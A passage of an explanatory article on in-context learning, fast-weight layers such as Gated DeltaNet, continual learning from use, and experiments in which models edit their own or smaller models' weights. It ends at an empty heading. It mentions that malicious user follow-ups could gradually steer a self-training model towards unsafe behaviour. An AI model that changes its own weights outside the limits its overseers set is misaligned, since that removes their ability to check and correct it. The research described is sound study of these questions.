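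Dherin and colleagues also write the sequence of implicit updates, one for each token of context, as a form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, because any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. They recover an actual gradient step on the error only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, much as von Oswald and colleagues did. Their experiments add some evidence, since the implicit updates in a transformer trained on regression reduced the error about as fast as fine-tuning on the same examples and pointed in similar directions. The same test on a language model would be useful.

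Dherin and colleagues looked for one fixed weight change that approximates the prompt's effect on all tokens. They fitted a matrix to as many as 100 sample queries, and in a one-layer regression model it also worked well on new queries. A fixed edit based on the formula did badly in a real language model. When Skianis and Likas wrote one into Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy without examples in the prompt averaged 12.8%, and the model got nothing right on translation or arithmetic. They warn that a better implementation might do better.

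Other edits in the same study did work. Skianis and Likas gave frontier models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, access to the small model's weights and 16 solved examples. In the runs they finished, the editing models raised the small model's accuracy on prompts without examples from almost nothing to between 88.5% and 93.0%, depending on which one made the edits. They usually measured how the examples shift the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, a shift researchers call a task vector, and wrote that vector into the weights, sometimes changing only a few thousand numbers. But when the question was worded differently, accuracy fell to 13% for one editing model's versions, while ordinary prompting still reached 89%. Processing such prompts many times had not changed the small model's weights. Much of a prompt's effect can be written into the weights, but only if somebody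 runs a separate procedure to do it.

### Layers that update a matrix while reading

The matrix M is only theoretical, but some recent models do change a matrix with every token they read. *MemBodied* (2026) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 work on "fast weights", which change quickly while ordinary weights change slowly. *SWGDN* (2026) explains that in today's versions, the fast matrix changes with the input, while the weights that produce the keys and values come from training.

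Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced a widely used version called Gated DeltaNet. It replaces the growing KV cache of an attention layer with a matrix S of fixed size. For every token, the trained weights compute a key k, a value v and a query q, as in attention. They also compute two numbers between 0 and 1: α sets how much of the old matrix to keep, and β sets how strongly to write the new value. The layer then updates the matrix:

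S_new = αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The layer's output is S_new multiplied by q.

The rule is easier to read with α = 1, when it becomes

S_new = S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

Sk is what the matrix currently returns for the key k, and v is what it should return, so Sk − v is the error. If the loss is half the squared length of that error, ½|Sk − v|², it changes with each entry of S at a rate equal to the error in that entry's row times the key's number in that entry's column, so the gradient is (Sk − v)kᵀ. The rule is therefore the same formula that trained the one-weight toy model, with β as the learning rate. *Depth Memory* (2026) traces this delta rule to Widrow and Hoff, who published it in 1960. If α is below 1, the layer shrinks the old matrix first and then takes the same step. Yang and colleagues compare the shrinking to weight decay, which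 is common in ordinary training.

Suppose a text first gives a meeting's location as Leeds and later changes it to York. Let the key for the meeting be (1, 0), the value for Leeds (4, 0) and the value for York (0, 4), and let every entry of S start at zero.

1. At the mention of Leeds, let α = 1 and β = 0.5. The empty matrix returns (0, 0), so the error is (−4, 0). The update gives S the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the key now retrieves (2, 0). The loss has fallen from 8 to 2.
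2. At the mention of York, let α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. Shrinking changes the first row to (1.8, 0), so the key retrieves (1.8, 0) and the error is (1.8, −4). The update gives S the rows (0.9, 0) and (2, 0). The key now retrieves (0.9, 2), which is closer to York than to Leeds.

A simpler layer that only adds values would have returned (4, 4), an even mixture of the two cities. The delta rule does better because it looks up the value the matrix already holds for the key and corrects it.

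The step can also overshoot, as the toy model's did with a learning rate of 0.3. With α = 1, each update multiplies the error by 1 − β|k|². If β = 0.5, a key of length 1 halves the error. A key of length 2 multiplies it by −1, so the error changes sign without shrinking, and longer keys make it grow. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Gated DeltaNet rescales its keys to length 1 because it would otherwise be unstable. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed learning rate doesn't suit inputs of varying size, and it scales the step to the input.

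Later versions refine the gates. As *SDG* (2026) explains, Kimi Delta Attention lets different parts of the key fade at different rates, and Gated DeltaNet-2 has separate controls for erasing and writing. The layer predicts the gates from the token without using the matrix's contents, so only the correction depends on those contents.

A fixed-size matrix saves memory on long texts, but it can't store everything. Once there are more keys than the matrix has columns, some keys must overlap, and writing one value disturbs others. Yang and colleagues tested whether models with 1.3 billion weights could find a number hidden in an essay. Gated DeltaNet found it 92.2% of the time at 4,000 tokens and 29.6% of the time at 8,000, which was twice the length it had trained on. On retrieval tasks with real documents, it averaged 30.6%, a standard transformer averaged 37.0%, and a model that combined fixed-size-matrix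 layers with attention averaged 40.1%.

Developers now commonly mix them. Qwen's 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model has 32 layers, with three Gated DeltaNet layers before each full-attention layer. *Hybrid Attention 模型*, a documentation page for the caching software LMCache, lists other model families with layers of this kind, including Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. In Qwen3.5, according to *What Broke & Why*, each matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns. If the 9-billion-weight model keeps one matrix for each of the 32 heads (parallel units) that handle values, its 24 Gated DeltaNet layers hold about 12.6 million changing numbers, equal to 0.14% of its weight count.

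### In what sense this is learning

A Gated DeltaNet layer has an example, a loss, a gradient and a learning rate, and its step usually reduces the loss. It is hard to deny that this is learning during inference, at least in the narrow sense. It differs from a training run in most other ways:

| | Training step | Gated DeltaNet step |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The stored weights | A temporary matrix |
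| What the loss measures | Error against text, ratings or tests from outside the model | Error in recalling a value that the model computed |
| Learning rate | Developers set it | Trained weights compute it for each token |
| How long the change lasts | As long as the checkpoint stays in use | Until the end of the sequence |

If a user writes that the meeting is in York when it is in Hull, the layer will store York, and its measured error will be small. The layer learns what the text says, but the update doesn't check whether the text is true or whether the model's answers are good.

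Some researchers doubt even the narrow description. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied related layers, which also train a small temporary network on keys and values as they read. (Other methods called "test-time training" change a model's real weights.) Extra gradient steps made the network fit the keys and values more closely, lowering the inner loss, but made the models worse at their tasks. If the layers worked by memorising, a closer fit should have helped. The researchers also retrained models from scratch with the sign of the gradient reversed, so that every step increased the inner loss. One language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19.

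They explain this by showing that the layers are equivalent to a form of linear attention. On this view, the inner "training" is another way of mixing information from earlier tokens, and the surrounding weights can adapt to a reversed sign during ordinary training. Their algebra covers a broad class of layers that includes the delta rule, but it is less clear that the result of the sign experiment extends to it. The language model they tested uses a simple product as its inner loss, so reversing the sign of the loss is equivalent to reversing the sign of the values. The delta rule uses squared error, so a reversed step would increase the error each time a key recurred, and the matrix would presumably grow without bound unless the gate shrank it fast enough. The delta rule does correct its stored values, as the York example shows, but a model that contains it does not necessarily use it as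 a memory in the way its designers pictured.

It is much clearer that the trained weights stay fixed. According to PyTorch, the server keeps a separate changing matrix for each request. The trained weights that produce k, v, q, α and β are the same for every user and token. The file and memory checks from the previous section would show no change if they excluded the temporary matrix.

Servers sometimes keep the matrix after a request ends. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes software that saves it along with the attention cache, so the server doesn't have to reprocess the same opening text in a later request. If a thousand users' requests begin with the same long instructions, the server can compute the matrix for those instructions once and start every request from a copy. This saves time but adds no knowledge, since processing the instructions again would produce the same matrix,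 up to rounding. A user who tells the model about York changes only the matrix for that conversation, and the next user's conversation starts from a new copy of the saved one.

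## Experiments that train models on what they meet in use

A Gated DeltaNet layer loses what it has stored when the conversation ends. To make that information last, somebody has to run a procedure that writes it into the model's trained weights. Researchers have tried many such procedures, using interactions with real users, interactions with programs that imitate users, or invented facts. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what the model learned earlier.

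### How new training damages old knowledge

A toy model with two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned fact A, that the input (1, 1) goes with 4, by setting both weights to 2. It is then trained only on fact B, that the input (1, 0) goes with 6. Because x₂ is zero, the gradient for w₂ is zero and only w₁ changes, from 2 to 6. The model now gets B right, but its answer for A has risen from 4 to 8.

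The model had room for both facts, since weights of 6 and −2 give the right answer each time. But nothing in the training on B pushed w₂ towards −2. There are four usual defences:

- **Replay** mixes old examples into the new training data. With A and B together, gradient descent finds 6 and −2. Replay requires the old data, though, or a substitute for it. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, for example, uses the model's own outputs, filtered by a score.
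- **Penalties on change** add to the loss whenever a weight moves away from its old value. If the loss is (w₁ − 6)² + (w₁ − 2)², the best w₁ is 4. The model then answers 6 for A and 4 for B, so it is wrong by 2 on both.
- **Adapters** leave the original weights alone, so a developer can remove a bad update. While an adapter is switched on, however, it can disturb old answers like any other change.
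- **Self-distillation** uses a copy of the model as a teacher. As *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one version, training also pulls the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This limits changes in the output, whatever happens to the individual weights.

### Twenty invented facts

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested how long a model retains a fact as it learns others. They wrote invented facts one at a time into Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. One such fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In the main experiments, they trained a new adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

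The experiment compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same sentence in two formats, and the other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The test questions were new to the model. Some asked it to state the fact, and others required it to use the fact, for instance to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient scoring accepted any answer that contained the fact, while strict scoring required the right conclusion. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model can recite a fact but not use it.

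The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated sentences and 3 to 4 with varied examples. Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences, so the models could simply have learned what to conclude. A control designed to rule this out used 24 varied recall questions and restatements, with no worked applications, and still cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

After twenty writes, models trained on repeated sentences correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts under strict grading, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

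It would be natural to conclude that varied examples store a fact more firmly. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by writing one fact, then ten more, and varying the data for each part separately. The table gives accuracy on the first fact after all the writes:

| Data for the first fact | Ten later facts from repeated sentences | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
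| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the researchers taught the first fact made no clear difference to whether the model retained it. Retention depended on how they taught the later facts, possibly in part because training on one repeated sentence moves the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples. The experiment did not control for that difference.

The models retained some information about the forgotten facts. In 54 cases from the repeated-sentence runs, a model failed every question about a fact, but in the median case it kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given to a sentence stating the fact. Its wrong answers mostly contained material from a later fact. An earlier version of the paper, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), followed some facts through up to 100 later writes. It reports that putting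 a forgotten fact in the prompt restored accuracy to 77–80%, and concludes that context is more reliable than weights for facts that must survive later writes.

Some of the usual methods for preventing forgetting helped little here. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with a penalty that pushed each new adapter to read from directions the earlier adapters didn't use, and 44.4% without it. Self-distillation retained between 13% and 31%, less than the 46% from training directly on varied examples.

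### Learning from a user's next message

Self-distillation looks more promising for teaching a model how to behave. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often correct itself once it has read a user's complaint. They make that correction last by training the model without the complaint to imitate the same model with it:

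1. Take a conversation, the model's answer, and the user's next message.
2. Compute the probability of each token of the answer, given only the conversation before it.
3. Add the user's next message to the prompt, labelled as a future message, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new answer.
4. For each token, take the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first.
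5. Update the weights to make tokens with a positive result more probable and tokens with a negative result less probable.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that it should have said only yes or no. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.5 before the model read the objection and 0.05 after, the logarithm of 0.05/0.5 is about −2.3, so training makes the comma much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the logarithm of that ratio is only about 0.12, so training barely changes it. With enough such examples, the model should learn to stop after "YES" before anyone complains.

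The teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in having one more message in its context. No person labels the answer as good or bad. Instead, the model scores it based on its own interpretation of what the user wrote. If the model misinterprets the feedback, it will train on that misinterpretation.

For their main test, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They trained on 14,000 conversations from a curated subset, which keeps the roughly 3% of WildChat that contains signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for correction. They also tried 14,000 conversations picked at random. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

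| Test | Before training | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small, and most nearly disappear with random conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. Still, the method did far better than ordinary fine-tuning on the logged answers, which cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy every answer in the data, including those that users disliked.

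The Qwen models had not taken part in the WildChat conversations, so this experiment shows a model learning from other models' users. The researchers used simulated users to test whether a model could learn from its own use. After Qwen3-4B was trained on 50 interactions with a user who wanted concise, casual answers, a judge preferred it to the original more than 85% of the time. After 200 interactions, the figure was more than 95%. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the answers, which may have inflated these results. In another run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, from 500 interactions each, without losing the earlier ones. This contrasts with the result for the invented facts, although preferences that don't conflict are presumably easier to keep than twenty unrelated facts.

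An unrelated follow-up, such as a sudden request for 27 × 4, produces almost no update. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself tell a malicious follow-up from a helpful one, so users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Which feedback should last

Even honest feedback may apply only to the task at hand. A user who asks for a kitchen analogy in one explanation doesn't want kitchens in every later answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each follow-up into parts before training on any of it. Their system, SLIFT, published in August 2026, sorts the parts into three groups:

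- **Fix:** something every valid answer to the original request needed, such as a correct fact or a length limit the user had set.
- **Spec:** an optional refinement that suits some requests, such as the kitchen analogy.
- **Null:** anything that gives no reliable lesson about the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the feedback segments as fixes, 42.9% as optional refinements, and 37.7% as containing nothing to learn from. Only the fixes justified changing the model's default behaviour.

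SLIFT trains one adapter on the fixes, using a version of the self-distillation method above. A second adapter reads the request and the first adapter's answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a refinement. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised the average score of Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 53.2. Using the same adapter for fixes and refinements raised it only to 51.1, and Kleine Buening's method lowered it to 48.7.

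SLIFT gained about 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval with real conversations as training data, but its win rate on new requests from the same source rose by only about one point. Li and colleagues offer a likely reason. By their measure, simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, while real users did so on 50.4%. Results with simulated users, including the preference experiments above, probably overstate how quickly a model would learn from real ones.

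Sorting a message means deciding what should change. In SLIFT, the model does this for each message, following a rubric that the researchers wrote.

### An adapter for each user

Because any single user provides little data, *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains one shared network, called a hypernetwork, on many users' histories. The hypernetwork reads a person's interactions and outputs the weights of an adapter in a single pass. It also keeps a fixed-size record for each user and updates it as new interactions arrive, so it never has to reread the whole history.

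With Qwen2.5-7B as the frozen base model, WASP takes up 8.7 megabytes per user. For a history of 20,000 tokens, training a separate adapter takes over 100 times as much computation per update as WASP does. On classification tasks, such as tagging films the way a particular user would, WASP averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a model that had the user's full history in its prompt. The two were closer on writing tasks. Among users least like those in the training data, the model with the full history scored slightly higher on writing, with a word-overlap score of 0.378 against WASP's 0.369.

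WASP changes the adapter during use without computing a gradient. The researchers used gradients earlier, to train the hypernetwork. An optional rule can start an update when the current adapter begins to predict a user's responses badly. Xie and colleagues set the threshold for this rule, but nobody needs to approve each update. Their tests mostly concern tastes and writing styles, so they don't show whether a generated adapter could teach a model a new skill.

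### Weights that change for one task

Another group of methods, called test-time training, avoids much of the problem of forgetting by discarding the weight changes. A program trains some of a model's weights on the input the model is about to answer, lets the model answer, and then usually restores the old weights. As in the main phase of ordinary training, the training signal is how well the model predicts each next token.

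Researchers usually run these experiments to help models handle long documents. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) presents a model that keeps training on the text as it reads, which compresses the text into its weights. The developers choose its starting weights by meta-learning, which means training the model in advance to learn well from these later updates. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it runs 2.7 times faster than a model with full attention.

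The method takes a lot of computation on an ordinary model. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one training step on all the weights takes as much computation as generating 1.2 tokens for every token of context, so a 100,000-token context requires the equivalent of writing about 120,000 tokens before the answer begins. The step also makes the KV cache useless, because the new weights would produce different keys and values. The paper proposes changing only the weights that compute queries, which the cache doesn't store, and reusing the cached keys and values. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) instead calculates its update with a direct formula and applies it before the model starts to write.

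Test-time training changes a model's weights during inference, though only comparing the copies in working memory would reveal it. If a provider saved these changes instead of discarding them, its model would learn from use, but the provider would again face forgetting and the cost of keeping separate weights for each user.

### Comparing the methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B. Some rewrite the model's instructions, some train its weights by imitation or reinforcement learning, and some compress context into a small component or a temporary change.

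In one experiment, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained the model on tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, improved quickly on finance but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. So forgetting can also occur in text, if a program keeps rewriting it to suit the latest task. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting points.

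The ranking changed when the task was to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The scores here run from 0 to 1:

- **Rewritten instructions.** GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on them reached only 0.24. Its score on facts that had not changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26.
- **Self-distillation.** The score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Holding the model close to its earlier self did not protect what it knew.
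- **Online reinforcement learning.** GRPO, which rewards correct answers, was the only weight-changing method that did not trade unchanged facts against changed ones.
- **Context compression.** Scores on changed facts stayed close to those of the original model.

GRPO did badly when the signal was weak. It got worse at predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days, while self-distillation reached about 62% on future years. No method was best in every case, and the choice seems to depend on whether the old knowledge is still true.

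ImprintBench, a benchmark introduced in *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, uses news events, changes to programming interfaces and users' evolving histories to test whether a system replaces outdated information, combines new facts with old ones, brings up a fact when it is only indirectly relevant, and recognises gaps in its knowledge. Systems that look information up and systems that train on it both failed in systematic ways. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) likewise finds that most existing methods of either kind struggle when facts keep changing.

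### Weights or notes

Researchers disagree about what follows for deployed models. Some expect continual learning in weights to become practical soon and regard notes as a workaround. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that systems that learn continuously must move information from tokens into weights, because a growing context eventually takes up more memory than the model itself. Baseten sells a product in this area, and its researchers ran the invented-facts study, in which the first version's results favoured context.

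Others think that notes, search and long contexts are enough. They can point out that text is easier to correct than weights and doesn't interfere with the rest of the model. In a discussion of the essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes replies that a longer context can't help if a model needs an idea outside the range of hypotheses it can consider.

For single facts, putting text in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. With the fact in the prompt, the original Qwen3 model answered 91% of the invented-facts questions correctly under lenient marking, and no method of writing facts into the weights came close to that after twenty writes. The case for using the prompt is weaker for preferences, since WASP often beat a prompt containing the user's whole history. None of these experiments really tests Byrnes's objection, which concerns ideas that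 are new to the model.

These experiments also don't establish what a frontier service could do. The weight-training experiments with reported results used models of 4 to 14 billion weights, often with extended reasoning switched off, while the base model for Cursor's Composer 2 is more than 70 times as large as the biggest of them. Size might help with some problems and not others. Qwen3-8B learned from user feedback without the losses seen in Qwen3-4B, but both models had about the same gap between reciting a fact and using it. Pretraining also matters. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during pretraining, made models better at learning later. It also found that the model that predicted text best after pretraining wasn't always the one that learned best.

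The procedures also differ, since O'Neill's team wrote one fact at a time, whereas Cursor trains on large batches of interactions. Large, mixed updates might work even though twenty tiny ones failed, and a method that works with a simulated user may not be safe for a service learning from millions of real users. *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether frontier systems improve with experience in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. Outsiders can run such a test on the products companies offer, but not on weight updates a company has tried only internally.

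## Experiments in which a model chooses the change to its own weights

In the experiments described so far, researchers fixed the procedure that turned experience into new weights. In a smaller group of experiments, the model chooses part of that procedure. It may write the examples for its own fine-tuning, or work out new values for its weights and save them without any training.

### A model that writes its own training examples

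Zweiger, Pari and colleagues presented the best-known system of the first kind, SEAL, in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They gave Qwen2.5-7B short factual passages and asked it to list what follows from each. They call such a list a self-edit, and it goes through two loops:

- **Inner loop.** A program trains an adapter on the passage and the list. The adapted model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy becomes the list's reward.
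- **Outer loop.** The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages. The program keeps the best list for each passage and trains the model to write more like it. It discards the adapted copies from the inner loop.

So the outer loop teaches the model to write useful study notes, and the facts in the 50 passages are only practice material. One round needs 750 inner loops, because the program tries each list three times, and takes about six hours on two H100 chips. After two rounds, the researchers tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions:

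| Training data | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, all 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's lists, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's lists, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The lead over GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, is about seven questions in the first column, which could easily be due to chance, and is larger in the second. The outer loop added 7.3 points in the first column and 2.8 in the second.

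In another test, a model with one billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It picked the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, which tokens should count towards the loss, and which transformations of the examples to add. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. A configuration designed by people scored 100%, but only because the researchers had selected eight puzzles that it could solve.

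SEAL, whose reward didn't include retention, also suffers from catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues had it learn one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse.

The model has limited freedom in SEAL. Gradient descent still changes the weights, and computing the reward requires questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write the questions too, which would give it control over part of the scoring, but they didn't try it.

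### Edits by a stronger model

A model can edit weights directly, without gradient descent. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra found a cause of Qwen's repetitive output and changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

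Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, object to the description more than to the result. They show that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, a known technique that shifts a model's hidden states in a chosen direction. The prompt had also named repetition as a possible problem. In their view, Astra behaved like a clever researcher using a standard tool, and they improved on its edit by training one part of it. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that the evidence from the post's eight experiments is uneven, with some resting on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers. The team did release its complete logs.

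In all these experiments, as in those of Skianis and Likas, a frontier model edited the weights of a much smaller model rather than its own.

### A model edits itself

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* removes the stronger model. In this study from November 2026, the editor and the edited model are both Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model in which 48 of the 64 layers are Gated DeltaNet layers. Each session opens with a message that tells the model the weights are its own and asks it to become better at competition mathematics by changing them. It receives:

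- its graded answers to 256 practice problems;
- about 3,000 practice problems with reference answers;
- a Python session, good for 200 code runs, in which it can load its weights and save new values;
- 20 "forward passes", each of which is a request for a whole batch of answers or for a reading of its hidden states.

The Python session rejects code that uses gradients or optimisers. The model may not edit certain parts of itself, including its output layer, or simply make itself stop thinking early on every problem. Its edits affect only a copy that it tests, so the weights it reasons with don't change during the session.

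The researchers supplied a small function for one type of edit:

W_new = W − αuuᵀW

W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, u is a direction (a vector of length 1), and α sets the strength of the edit. Multiplying an output by uᵀ gives the size of its part along u. The edit removes a fraction α of that part and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. For example, if the output is (5, 10) and u is (0.6, 0.8), the part along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. With α = 0.05, the edit reduces that part by 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, to 10.45, and the output becomes (4.67, 9.56).

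In one early session, the model found that nearly all its finished answers were correct and that it lost most of its marks by running out of tokens. It first tried editing late layers, where the hidden states of finished and unfinished answers differed most, but its tests showed that those edits did harm. It then averaged its hidden states at layer 8 over 20 finished answers and over 20 unfinished ones, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and removed 5% of that direction from two weight matrices.

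In those paired tests, the original and the edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds, and the program counts the answers that only one of them gets right. In the last test of the layer-8 edit, 14 answers were right only with the edit and 4 only without it. If the edit had no effect, each of those 18 answers would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least that favourable to the edit would occur about 1.5% of the time. That figure makes the evidence for the edit look slightly stronger than it is, because each problem was answered three times and answers to the same problem tend to agree. Over all three tests of the edit, results improved on 12 problems and worsened on 2.

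On new problems this edit gained only 1.1 points. The researchers then changed the rules so that the model could test up to four edits side by side, and so that a program checked the chosen edit on 256 reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. They ran eight sessions this way. For each submitted edit they measured accuracy on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each:

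| Session | What the model did | Change on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the "time-step bias" by 3.0 in seven Gated DeltaNet layers | +0.5 points, compatible with zero |
| 2 | Subtracted five times the part along one direction at layer 63 | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4, 7 | Submitted nothing, because its own tests rejected every edit | none |
| 5, 6 | Withdrew its edit after a gain of only 0.2 points on the reserved problems | none |
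| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 Gated DeltaNet layers | +6.6 points |

The time-step bias affects the gate that controls how much of its old matrix a layer keeps, so raising the bias makes the layer forget faster. According to the model's explanation, its long reasoning gets stuck less often as a result. The gain in session 8 has a 95% interval of 5.0 to 8.1 points, so it is probably not due to chance.

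### What the 6.6 points consist of

An answer that reaches the limit of 16,384 tokens counts as wrong, whatever the model had worked out by then. This happened to 33.6% of the original model's answers and to 26.1% after the edit from session 8. Dividing the correct answers by the finished ones gives accuracy among finished answers:

- **Original model:** 57.2 / 66.4 = 86.1%
- **Session 8:** 63.8 / 73.9 = 86.3%
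- **Session 2:** 61.3 / 71.2 = 86.1%

So nearly all of the gain comes from finishing more often. If the extra answers that now finish belong to harder problems, as they may, reasoning could have improved slightly even though accuracy on finished answers stayed at 86%, but there is no sign of a large improvement. The edit is still useful because it adds no computation. A higher token limit might let some of the same answers finish, but it would use more computation on every long answer.

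The study's gains don't compound over its eight consecutive sessions, though the abstract's description of accuracy that "only rises" could be misread that way. Every session starts from the original weights, the sessions differ only in their random seed, and a newly submitted edit replaces the previous one. The three submitted edits happened to come in order from worst to best, which would occur one time in six if the order were random. If session 8 had come first, the same rule would have replaced its edit with a worse one. If the five withdrawn sessions count as zero, the average gain per session is 1.4 points.

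The experiment could have tested whether an edited model can edit itself again and improve further, but it didn't, so the question remains open. If the model can fix only unfinished answers, the gains would run out once it finishes most of its answers. The researchers list further rounds as future work.

The model did not work out the layer-8 edit entirely by itself. The researchers told it to study its wrong and unfinished answers first, and gave it a ready-made function for weakening a direction. Wang and colleagues' objection to Astra's edit therefore also applies to the layer-8 edit, which the researchers themselves class with known methods. The objection applies less to session 8, where the best edit was a uniform change to the time-step bias. The model picked that setting out of its own architecture, and the researchers had supplied no function for changing it.

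### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model edited badly or no good edit existed. To separate the two, the researchers deliberately damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal spread. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. The researchers then had the intact model repair the copy, telling it only that some values were wrong.

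The model first guessed that the damage was in the earliest layers, and several edits based on that guess failed. It then compared the largest weight with the median weight in each matrix it examined. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than about 162 in the others. The model had concluded that the damage was widespread, so it capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix and 19 others. Accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The other 19 matrices were intact, and capping only the damaged one would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

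The repair also worked on images, which the model had not used in the session. Accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

This is good evidence that the model can find a fault by inspecting weights, but the fault was extremely conspicuous. Noise 20 or 60 times the normal spread had barely affected accuracy, so the researchers needed something extreme to break the model. Subtler damage, such as a false fact or a bad habit from training, wouldn't stand out in a list of the largest values.

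### Why the smaller models failed

The same family's smaller models did badly on both tasks. About 90% of the 2B model's code runs failed, and it reasoned that it had no weights to edit. The 4B model ran 17 paired tests, and its edited version solved nothing in any of them. It kept adding edits, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9B model added random noise to its last layers. It tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not show a loss of accuracy, and then submitted it. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero. None of the three repaired its damaged copy.

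The researchers conclude that the ability "emerges with scale". They may be right, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. In its session with the same token limit, the 27B model also withdrew its edit, and it succeeded only under settings that the smaller models never got. The models' behaviour is better evidence for this conclusion than their scores. The 27B model measured something before each change and dropped edits that failed, while the 4B and 9B models mostly guessed.

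The study refutes the common claim that a model cannot improve its own weights without a training run. An open model did so, on problems it had never seen, without gradients or help from a stronger model. Trying edits and keeping those that score well is optimisation in a broad sense, but the model itself proposed the edits and decided which to keep. It needed at most 20 batches of tests, which took little compute.

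### Ability and permission

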